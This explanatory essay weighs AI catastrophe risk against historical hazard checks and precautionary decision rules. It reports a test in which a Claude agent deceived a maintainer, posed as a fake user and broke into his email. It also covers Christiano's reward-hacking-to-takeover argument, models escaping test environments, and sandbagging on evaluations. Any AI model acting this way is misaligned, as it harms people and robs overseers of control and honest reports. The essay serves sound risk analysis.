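Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible, such as better reporting of AI failures. People can support these without a precise estimate of the risk. But they concede that some policies would reduce one risk while increasing another. For example, making powerful AI widely available would help society cope with ordinary misuse but make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such policies cautiously for now, which makes sense only if they consider an uncontrollable superintelligence fairly unlikely.

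They do seem to have a rough number in mind. When Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, they remarked that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which implies a figure of around 0.015%. One reader objected that uncertainty also applies to their own prediction that restricting AI would probably increase the danger.

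It is more honest to explain what supports a rough estimate than to give the estimate alone. If Khan had said "15%, but almost all of that is ignorance", officials would have known that research could change the figure a lot.

### A mechanism of harm

People can reduce their ignorance by asking how a system would cause harm. If telescopes showed the alien starship slowing down as it approached, we would know that something was steering it. If they instead showed large holes in the hull, the ship would be just as unprecedented but more likely to be a wreck.

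In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, the computer scientist Paul Christiano described a takeover as one way AI could cause harm. Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI models on people's ratings of their answers. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant that AI systems would be in charge, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. He said that if development continued as fast as possible, the odds were something like a coin flip.

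According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, Christiano and his host, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, worry that training rewards a model for getting a high score and not for actually helping people. Step by step, the worry is roughly this:

1. Developers score a model's work, and training strengthens whatever behavior earned high scores.
2. The people and programs that do the scoring can't check everything, so work that only looks good sometimes scores as well as work that is good.
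3. The model therefore learns to get high scores by whatever means are available, including deception.
4. A more capable model finds more ways to do this that the graders miss.
5. A model that is capable enough may find that the surest way to succeed is to take control from the people who could correct it.

None of the first three steps is specific to AI. In 1902 the French rulers of Hanoi paid a bounty for each rat's tail, and some people cut off the tails but left the rats alive to breed. Christiano's argument would be just as worrying if AI were a hundred years old, and it might not apply at all to an unprecedented AI system trained in some other way.

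His history also suggests that his argument doesn't rest on AI being new. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as having long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. AI was also new when he believed that. He told his Toronto audience that the events of the previous three to six months had alarmed people who followed the field closely.

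One of his examples came from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. While trying to complete a challenge, a Claude agent posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. When a human maintainer stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second persona posing as an ordinary user to support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email.

This is good evidence for the middle of the argument, because it shows a model competently deceiving people to finish a task. It is much weaker evidence for the last step, because someone had given the agent its task, and deceiving one maintainer is a long way from overpowering a government.

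Narayanan and Kapoor question a different step in the argument. They accept that models trained to maximize a score can behave absurdly, and mention a program that was supposed to win a boat race but kept going in circles, hitting the same targets for points. They expect such systems to prove useless in the real world before they become dangerous. This is true of the boat program but not of the Claude agent, which was far from useless.

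Splitting a warning into parts also shows where people disagree. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview from that month, Patel (2026) asked about the coming year. Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within that time at about one in three if nobody slowed down, and said that the risk of a takeover was closer to 10% than to 1%. He thought the risk would be significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead without serious precautions. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, his estimates imply that superintelligence built this way would have a more than 30% chance of taking over. A sceptic can reject the one in three, the 30% or both. Both numbers rest on personal judgment, and neither follows from the argument about scores alone.

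Christiano's warning leads to predictions that researchers can check. Models should cheat more on tasks where cheating is hard to detect, and less when developers improve the grading. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but he thinks no single current method has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. His warning would be much weaker if cheating became rare and stayed rare as models became more capable, and if thorough searches for hidden cheating found little.

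## How three earlier unprecedented hazards were checked

Scientists have had to judge unprecedented dangers several times. In the 1940s physicists asked whether a nuclear explosion could set the air on fire, and in the 1970s biologists asked whether altered bacteria could start an epidemic. Around 2000, physicists asked whether a new particle collider could destroy the Earth. They all looked for evidence about how the harm would happen, because they couldn't judge whether it would happen from the newness of the technology alone.

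### Igniting the atmosphere

The fear was that a nuclear bomb would heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei. Because air is mostly nitrogen, the energy released would heat the surrounding air and spread the reaction around the world. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, a leader of the American bomb project, as saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than taking that chance.

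The physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the case against ignition in a 1946 report. They compared the energy that hot air would gain with the energy it would lose. A damp log goes out when you take the match away because it loses heat faster than it produces it. Hot air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse, and loses it when electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air without heating it much. If the loss is greater than the gain at every temperature, the reaction dies out wherever it starts.

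Nobody had measured how often nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure. Even then, the air would lose more energy than it gained at every temperature. The margin was smallest at a little over 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose about 1.6 times as much energy as it gained. They added that no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. They also noted that in a large enough volume of hot air, the electrons would lose even more energy by colliding with light.

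By then the United States had exploded five atomic bombs. Physicists had done calculations before the first test, in July 1945, but Teller wrote in October 1945 that those calculations had extrapolated further from known facts. The 1946 report called for more work because its argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

Compton later put a number on the risk. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) cites the novelist Pearl Buck's report that Compton would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent, a physicist, could not see how any calculation had produced such a figure. He asked Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem. Bethe thought Compton had made the figure up and that it was far too high. The energy argument was a good reason to think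 ignition impossible, but it gave no probability.

Countries have since exploded more than 500 nuclear devices in the atmosphere. In 1979 two physicists at Livermore, an American weapons laboratory, calculated what igniting the oceans would require. The water would need to contain about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does, and the bomb would need a yield of 20 million megatons, compared with about 50 megatons for the largest bomb ever tested.

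### Castle Bravo

The same community of physicists seriously underestimated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test on March 1, 1954. They expected 6 to 7 megatons, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, but the bomb yielded 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached nearby islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

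The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. They knew the lithium-6 in the bomb's fuel would contribute to the explosion, but they supposedly treated the rest, which was mostly lithium-7, as almost inert. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) repeats this account and uses Bravo as an example of a good theory applied through too narrow a model.

That explanation, which experts repeated for decades, now seems to be wrong. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, agree that physicists in early 1954 knew little about lithium-7. One estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold between March and July of that year. But when Los Alamos simulated the test with modern computer codes, lithium-7 added little to the yield, and Livermore's codes gave similar results.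 Bates and Chadwick suspect that the original forecast, which was off by about a factor of two, had some other fault, perhaps in how it described materials under extreme pressure. They think the true cause may never be known.

An error as large as Bravo's would have wiped out the ignition report's margin of 1.6 if that margin had been a best guess. But Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had based their calculation on assumptions that exaggerated the danger. They only had to show that the gain could not exceed the loss, so their conclusion could withstand errors that would ruin a forecast like Bravo's, which had to be accurate.

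### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumors in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who was teaching a summer course Mertz attended, feared the bacteria might give people cancer. As he recalls in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022), the experiment would have been the first of its kind. He telephoned Berg to object, and Mertz gave up the plan.

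Nobody knew how likely the danger was. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) explains that some batches of polio vaccine had contained SV40, and that many people who received the vaccine had antibodies to the virus. So people had already been exposed to the virus, but not inside a bacterium that could multiply in the gut.

In July 1974 Berg and other scientists published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment. *Trust in Science*, a paper comparing this episode with the later debate over gene editing, describes the first kind as giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the second as joining DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to DNA that could copy itself. Berg and his colleague Maxine Singer later wrote that every laboratory complied.

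About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide what to do next. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* states that little was known about whether laboratory bacteria could survive outside the lab, and even less about whether foreign DNA would help them do so. It recommends that most of the work resume, with precautions matched to the estimated risk.

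| Estimated risk | Main precautions added at each level |
|---|---|
| Minimal | Lab coats, no food or drink, prompt disinfection |
| Low | No sucking liquids into pipettes by mouth; safety cabinets for work that makes a fine spray |
| Moderate | Gloves, air pressure that keeps germs in, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Air locks, showers on leaving, treated exhaust air and waste, thoroughly tested weakened bacteria |

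The scientists also put off some experiments, such as copying the DNA of highly dangerous germs. They expected the weakened bacteria to help most, because such bacteria would die if they escaped, which could make the work many orders of magnitude safer. The rules were to be strictest at first and change as people learned more.

The American government issued guidelines for recombinant DNA research in 1976, and scientists, legislators and the public then fought for years over whether the research should continue. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that within a few years laboratory experience showed the dangers to be minimal, and that the guidelines allowed for amendments. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that scientists had by then done millions of experiments with no documented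 harm to public health, and that most of the work was unregulated. Biologists had also found that genes move between species in nature, so this part of the technique was less new than it had seemed.

Berg and Singer helped organize the conference, so they had some reason to remember it favorably. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) gives a less favorable account. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the pause was still in force. Later, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new safety rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. The good outcome was therefore partly due to the organisms being fairly harmless, and not only to people following the rules.

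### Particle colliders

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), near New York, began smashing gold nuclei together in 2000. Before it started, some people feared that it would make a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Others feared a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that might turn everything it touched into more of itself. A third possibility was that a collision would knock empty space into a lower-energy state, creating a bubble that spread at the speed of light and destroyed everything in its path.

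The laboratory asked four physicists to investigate. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concluded that known physics ruled out all three disasters. For instance, a dangerous strangelet would have to be stable, negatively charged and small enough for a collision to make, and theory suggested that each of these was unlikely.

The physicists also pointed out that a collider's collisions are new only in that people cause them. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been causing similar collisions for billions of years by hitting the Earth, the Moon and the stars. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) compares these with collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. The LHC was expected to produce about 10^17 collisions in each of its two main detectors. More than 3 × 10^22 cosmic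 rays with at least as much usable energy have struck the Earth since it formed, which is roughly 100,000 times the LHC's whole program. Across the visible universe, cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of about 10^31 LHC programs.

The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it appears from these numbers, partly because cosmic-ray collisions differ somewhat from those in a collider. A collider smashes two beams head-on, so whatever they create may be almost at rest and could stay in the Earth. A cosmic ray hits a nearly stationary target, so its products keep moving fast and might pass straight through the planet. The Earth would still be here even if cosmic rays had been making harmful black holes that flew off into space.

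Ellis and colleagues filled this gap with white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even an uncharged black hole. Old stars of both kinds still exist. For strangelets, Jaffe and colleagues used the Moon, which has survived about 10^28 collisions between iron nuclei. Another group used the rate at which stars explode, because a strangelet caught in a star would destroy the star.

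Each of these limits fails for some hypothetical kind of strangelet. If only gold nuclei produce strangelets, and only at rest, the Moon's survival is not evidence that RHIC is safe. If strangelets decay after a tiny fraction of a second, they would not last long enough in space to reach a star, but they might last long enough in a collider to do harm. Jaffe and colleagues replied that such hypotheticals don't make a disaster any more likely, and that their argument for RHIC's safety depended mainly on theory.

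With the bubble of altered space, survivors would again find no such disaster in their past, however likely one was. Observing distant stars doesn't help, because the bubble would arrive at the same moment as the light showing their destruction. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore relied on the Earth's late formation.

Suppose half of all habitable planets formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang and half formed at 9 billion, and that observers take equally long to evolve on both. If a disaster strikes each region about once in a billion years, a late planet's region has an e^−4, or 1.8%, chance of surviving the extra 4 billion years. About 1.8% of observers would then live on late planets, compared with 40% if disasters come once in 10 billion years. So finding yourself on a late planet favors the rarer disasters by about 22 to 1.

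The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this date with a detailed estimate of when planets formed, and concluded with 99.9% confidence that such disasters happen no more than once per billion years. Natural collisions should cause them at least 1,000 times as often as colliders would, so Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from colliders at no more than one in a trillion per year. If Teruji Thomas is right that survivors can trust their own history, they didn't need to use the Earth's formation date, but doing so reassures people who think he is wrong.

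RHIC and the LHC both went ahead, and neither has produced a dangerous strangelet or any sign of a black hole.

### When the safety argument is wrong

The physicist Michelangelo Mangano once put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10^−40, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The paper objects that the chance of a mistake in the estimate is much larger than that. Ord and colleagues turned this objection into a formula:

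P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

A safety report gives only the first of these probabilities. It might give one in a billion, while you think there is a 0.1% chance that its argument is flawed and a 1% chance of disaster if it is. The second half of the formula is then 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The first half is negligible by comparison, so your estimate should be about 10,000 times the report's. The same two assumptions change other reported risks as follows.

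| Risk in the report | Risk after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 990 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10^40 | 1 in 100,000 |

Once the reported risk is well below one in 100,000, better calculations no longer help, and only a more reliable argument can lower the estimate.

A 0.1% chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also count about 30 steps in the argument about exploding stars, so even a 0.01% chance of error at each step adds up to 0.3%.

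Kent found a plainer mistake in the first version of the RHIC review. That version gave limits on the risk under several assumptions, and described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving a comfortable margin of error. After Kent complained, the reviewers removed such remarks and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. By then, as Kent understood it, the government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) says that advances in string theory later undermined an early reason for thinking that colliders could not make black holes at all.

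The chance of disaster if the argument is flawed is much harder to estimate. Without the argument, you would have to fall back on your prior estimate, which for a collider may be far less than 1%. Ord and colleagues worked backward from the risk society might accept. If it would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. That is a fair criticism of the safety report, but it isn't evidence that the true figure is higher.

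A second argument helps if it can succeed where the first fails. The LHC's defenders had three about black holes:

1. Tiny black holes should evaporate almost at once.
2. If they don't, they probably can't lose their electric charge either, because both processes depend on similar physics. The Earth would then have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and it has survived.
3. If they are both stable and uncharged, dense stars would have caught them, and those stars have survived too.

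If each argument had an independent 0.1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. The real probability is surely higher, since the same small group of physicists wrote the arguments and could have made related mistakes. Ord and colleagues suggest having one team assess the risk and another attack the assessment.

The formula also lowers very high estimates. If an argument implies a 90% chance of disaster, but you think it has an even chance of being flawed and would put the risk at 2% without it, your estimate should be 46%.

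### Which of these checks exist for AI

Physicists could write the ignition report because they understood the mechanism well enough to set an upper limit on it. AI researchers have proposed mechanisms, such as Paul Christiano's account of how training could reward deception, but they have no law like the conservation of energy that limits what a trained model can do.

Testers can set a similar limit for weak models by giving a model every advantage, such as extra tools, expert hints and no safeguards, and seeing whether it still fails at a task it would need to do to cause a catastrophe. Like the physicists, they assume the worst. But the resulting limit on the model's abilities applies only to that model, whereas nitrogen behaves the same way every year. The limit could also be too low if the model deliberately did badly on the test.

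AI has no counterpart to cosmic rays, because no natural process has produced a large number of language models whose results people can inspect. The closest thing is the record of earlier models, which is weak evidence about new abilities.

Of the biologists' checks, small trials are the easiest for AI developers to copy. Developers can test a model in a sealed environment, give it a little more access at a time, and withdraw the access if something goes wrong. The incidents of 2026, in which models got out of test environments and into real companies' systems, show that this containment is not yet good enough. Asilomar's weakened bacteria would probably die if they escaped, but a copy of an AI model works on any suitable computer. AI models can also look for flaws in their test environments, which the bacteria could not do.

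The biologists also stopped before most of the commercial race began. The National Institutes of Health paid for most of the work and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. AI companies are already racing, largely with private money, so a voluntary pause would be harder to arrange and enforce.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that estimates of the risk from AI come from expert judgment rather than large trials, but argues that people often have to manage risks on that basis and that the claimed probabilities are far from tiny. The formula for flawed arguments therefore matters most when somebody claims that an AI system is extremely safe. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, but the argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall estimate becomes about one in 1,000, almost all of it from the possibility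 that the argument is flawed. The developer could reduce this estimate more by paying outsiders to look for mistakes than by refining the calculation.

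## When unfamiliar capabilities justify caution

If an AI system has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, it probably won't cause one, but that chance may still be high enough to justify expensive tests before release. People buy smoke alarms for the same reason, even though few of them expect a fire. Someone who argues for caution therefore only has to show that the precautions they recommend are worth the money and time they take, not that AI is likely to do great harm.

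### What a delay has to achieve

Suppose a company could release a new model now or spend six months on further tests. The delay would do 1 unit of harm, because people would go without the model's benefits. A catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm and has a 0.5% chance of happening if the company releases the model now. The expected harm from a catastrophe is then 0.005 × 1,000, or 5 units.

If the delay removes all the risk, it saves 5 units and loses 1, so it is well worth it. If it removes only a tenth of the risk, it saves 0.5 units and still loses 1, so the company should release the model now. The delay breaks even if it removes a fifth of the risk.

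| Probability of catastrophe | Units saved if delay removes all the risk | If it removes half | If it removes a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.5% | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 50 | 25 | 5 |

Delaying a model's release is worthwhile when the delay prevents more harm than it causes. Two people who agree about how dangerous a model is can therefore disagree about delaying it, because they expect the delay to prevent different amounts of harm. If a company does nothing for six months and then releases the same model to an equally unprepared world, it has only postponed the risk.

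A delay can also add risk. Suppose it halves the danger from this model, which reduces the expected loss by 2.5 units, but lets a careless competitor get ahead, which adds a 0.2% chance of catastrophe from the competitor's model. That added chance increases the expected loss by 2 units, so the net reduction is 0.5 units, less than the loss from the delay itself.

The 1,000 units are a guess, and someone who counts all future generations would use a much larger number. But treating extinction as infinitely bad would make the calculation useless, because releasing the model and delaying it both carry some chance of extinction, so both would have an infinite expected loss. Critics of Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes belief in God the best bet, have long raised the same problem.

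### The precautionary principle

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) arranges the principle's many versions from weak to strong. His example of a weak version is the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. In the strong version he criticizes, regulators must control any risk to people or the environment that scientists find minimally plausible, even if the evidence is speculative and the controls are very expensive.

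Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to the weak version of the precautionary principle. It is still useful because some people do demand certainty. In one survey he cites, almost a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. But the weak version only rules out lack of certainty as an excuse for doing nothing, and leaves open what to do.

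He objects that the strong version forbids every option, including doing nothing. Regulators who require years of tests for a new drug protect patients from a harmful one, but other patients may die waiting for a drug that works. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water could force small water companies to close, and their customers might then dig wells that contain even more arsenic. Each of these regulations may itself endanger health, so the strong version forbids the regulation as well as the activity it would restrict.

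Sunstein suggests that people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. They mind losses more than missed gains, and they worry more about unfamiliar risks than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are larger. Someone who pictures a new AI model helping a terrorist will think precaution clearly means holding it back, while someone who pictures it helping to cure a disease could be equally confident that precaution means releasing it.

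Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong version as a rule about who has to prove that something is safe. On this reading, the rule doesn't forbid everything, because it clearly requires the new activity to wait when evidence is missing. But the patients in Sunstein's examples also have to wait, so the rule still harms them even if the examples no longer make it contradictory.

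### Narrower rules

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a narrower principle in 2006. It uses the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, lists four conditions under which Gardiner would apply it:

1. Nobody knows anything about the probabilities of the outcomes.
2. The precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe.
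3. The precaution costs very little.
4. Every other option might lead to a catastrophe.

It is hard to disagree with taking a precaution under these conditions, and Steel considers that a weakness. Almost any sensible rule would recommend a precaution that is nearly free and certain to work, so Gardiner's cases don't show which rule to follow when the choice is difficult.

The conditions also seldom hold in large political decisions. Gardiner adapted them from the philosopher John Rawls, who used them in a thought experiment with two clearly defined options. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, object that climate policy doesn't offer such clear options, because nobody knows in enough detail what a carbon-free global energy system would look like. Strict rules might also drive factories to other countries, or bring a government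 to power that abandons climate policy.

A long worldwide pause in AI development would also be expensive, and nobody could be sure it would prevent a catastrophe. Smaller steps fit Gardiner's conditions better. For example, an electricity company that keeps a new model away from the controls of its power stations gives up little and rules out one kind of disaster.

Steel's own solution is proportionality, which he divides into two requirements, consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution must not also count against that precaution. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest precaution that meets the first requirement. Steel allows people to adjust how much evidence of danger they require, how bad the harm has to be, and what they do about it, as long as they apply the same standard to the remedy as to the threat.

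Suppose governments must prevent anything that could conceivably cause a catastrophe. A treaty to stop AI development, enforced by threats of war between nuclear powers, would fail the consistency test under this standard because a nuclear war is at least as conceivable as an AI catastrophe. A slightly stricter standard might require some evidence of how the catastrophe could happen. Requiring companies to test their models for a month before release would probably pass under that standard, because few people have described a plausible way for a month of testing to cause a catastrophe.

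Sunstein would also match the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls.

These rules still leave room for disagreement about how much weight the worst case deserves. Sunstein asks whether you would rather lose $20 for certain or take a 1% chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs slightly less on average ($19.80), but he says most people would choose the certain loss. They know the exact probability, so they are avoiding the risk of a large loss rather than uncertainty about its probability. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk aversion is also a better basis for the precautionary principle than aversion to unknown probabilities. A society with this preference could reasonably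 accept a delay even if its expected harms slightly exceeded its expected benefits.

### Doom before bliss

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that people's power to do damage had grown beyond their ability to predict it. When the stakes are that high and the forecasts that poor, he recommended giving "the prophecy of doom priority over the prophecy of bliss". Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, says that scholars generally credit Jonas with laying the theoretical foundation of the precautionary principle in a 1979 book in German.

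This is a rule for making decisions, so someone can follow it while believing that the hopeful forecast is just as likely to be right. Jonas thought people had to work at taking the gloomy forecast seriously, because we fear nuclear war, which could kill us, more readily than slow damage to people who will live long after us. He therefore thought we had a duty to imagine that damage vividly enough to be moved by it.

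The rule rests on a stricter principle that nobody may ever gamble with the existence of humanity or with what makes people human. Jonas offered this as a starting point and did not claim to have proved it. The principle implies that no benefit could justify releasing a model with a real chance of causing extinction.

There may be a prophecy of doom both for building a technology and for refusing to build it. Suppose a new AI system adds a 0.5% chance of extinction but reduces the chance of extinction from a pandemic from 1% to 0.2%. The total falls from 1% to 0.7%, so refusing to build the system is also a gamble with humanity's existence, and a slightly worse one. Jonas's principle doesn't determine which gamble to take. He limited it to well-grounded dangers, but that helps only if one danger is better supported than the other.

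Jonas also worried about what fear might do to politics. He considered whether only a well-meaning tyranny could impose enough restraint to prevent an ecological disaster, and some critics concluded that he favored one. Dinneen thinks they misread him, and that Jonas raised the possibility of tyranny as another warning, so that people would change their habits before someone forced them to.

### The freedom to innovate

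The futurist Max More proposed the opposite default, under which anyone who wants to restrict a technology would have to justify the restriction. *The Proactionary Principle* (2005) grew out of a 2004 meeting of the Extropy Institute, an organization that promoted human enhancement through technology. Under the principle, people would also deal with known dangers before hypothetical ones, treat natural and man-made risks alike, count the benefits lost by giving up a technology, and set a date for reconsidering each decision.

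More argues that if people had applied the precautionary principle widely in the past, we would not have chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. This is a good objection to a rule that requires proof of complete safety, but it is less relevant to the Rio Declaration, whose signatories agreed only that uncertainty was no excuse for inaction.

In his proactionary principle, Max More prefers to compensate people for harm and repair the damage instead of banning things. That works for a polluted river, but nobody could compensate the victims of an extinction. He also gives irreversible harms priority over temporary ones, so his principle has some room for caution about catastrophes.

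However, he would consider restrictions only if a harm is severe and significantly probable. Read strictly, this condition could exclude a 0.5% chance of losing 1,000 units, although eliminating that risk would be worth five times the cost in the example above. The condition also fits badly with his advice to choose the measure with the highest expected value.

### The value of waiting

Caution is most valuable when a step is irreversible and better information is coming. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), a paper on the development of wild land. If a government leaves a valley alone this year, it can still build a dam next year, but it can't reverse the decision once it floods the valley. They showed that the government should count the loss of that option against building now, even if it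 doesn't mind taking risks.

The same applies to a company deciding whether to publish an open-weight model, which it could not take back. Suppose there is a 90% chance that publication is harmless and brings 10 units of benefit, and a 10% chance that it does 60 units of harm. Publishing now has an average net benefit of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3 units, so it is better than never publishing.

But the company could wait a year. Suppose this would reduce the benefit from 10 units to 9, and tests during the year would show for certain whether the model is harmful. The company would then publish only if the model is harmless, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 9, or 8.1 units. The table compares this with three other cases.

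| Can the company take the model back? | What the tests reveal | Value of publishing now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Everything | 3 | 8.1 |
| No | Half of the harmful cases | 3 | 5.1 |
| No | Nothing | 3 | 2.1 |
| Yes, after a tenth of the harm | Everything | 8.4 | 8.1 |

The chance that the model is harmful is 10% in every row. Waiting is the better choice in the first two rows because the company learns something before it takes a step it can't undo. In the third row, the company learns nothing by waiting, so it gives up a unit of benefit and then takes the same risk. In the last row, it can withdraw the model, so it does better to publish now and find out whether the model is harmful.

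A company can often get some of the advantages of the last row by running the model on its own computers and giving people access over the internet. The company then learns from how people use the model and can still switch it off. This doesn't help if the first serious harm is irreversible.

Waiting can have irreversible effects too. A patient who dies during a year's delay can't benefit from a drug that the model later helps discover. Rules can also be hard to repeal once officials and companies have organized their work around them. So people who appeal to irreversibility should check for it both in waiting and in going ahead.

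Taken together, these examples show which premises the argument for caution needs:

1. The capability has a plausible way of causing harm far greater than the cost of being careful.
2. People could not repair the harm or take back the decision that led to it.
3. The proposed precaution would remove enough of the danger to be worth its cost, after allowing for any danger it adds.

A capability's newness is only an indirect reason for caution. People usually have the most to learn about a capability while it is new, so waiting and testing are more useful then.

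Lazar (2025), in *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, lists similar conditions for acting on a technology before the harm appears: progress is fast, discoveries could quickly come into wide use, the possible outcomes range from very good to very bad, and people have some influence over which outcome they get. He thinks AI clearly meets all of these except the second, which he calls contentious. But he argues that AI comes closer to meeting it than most earlier technologies did, because companies can add a new model to software that billions of people already use.

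Lazar's best example of early action is research on discrimination by algorithms. Researchers showed in advance that programs trained on past decisions would treat disadvantaged minorities unfairly, and they proposed ways to reduce the bias. The harm has so far been smaller than their work might have led people to expect, and Lazar thinks this is partly because of their warning. The researchers could describe how the harm would happen and test for it, which is much harder for a capability that nobody has discovered yet.

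### Restriction and resilience

Thompson calls AI abnormal partly because of risks that its developers did not foresee, and he thinks these risks may call for unusually strong rules. He wrote that he could understand a government that treated AI as abnormal and stopped companies from selling products it considered too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan quote this passage in their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute and take it as support for such rules, though they note that he was vague about the details.

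If someone discovers a dangerous ability in a model that is already public, criminals can use that ability as soon as defenders can. This is a good reason to restrict models with unknown capabilities before release.

But the fact that AI is unusual doesn't imply that governments should regulate it more heavily. *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code* makes this point and asks what harm a rule would prevent, at what cost, and with what side effects. These questions closely match the premises above.

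Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, falls on people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They don't reject every such measure, but they want a stronger justification the more of these features it has.

Kapoor and Narayanan's first objection is that nonproliferation is burdensome. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. Governments could enforce the rules to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent bottleneck, because the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to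 restrict open-weight models, license new releases and perhaps even control where researchers may travel.

They also fear for people's freedom. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals could use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later reversed most of the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to put any bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a much narrower version.

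These examples show that governments can overreact to a new technology, but they are a selective sample. Nuclear weapons are an example in favor of regulation, since few people would want governments to have left them unregulated.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. They suggest paying people who find flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids, using AI to test those systems, and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker doesn't use AI. Restrictions on AI companies, by contrast, could fail all at once if someone finds a much cheaper way to train a model.

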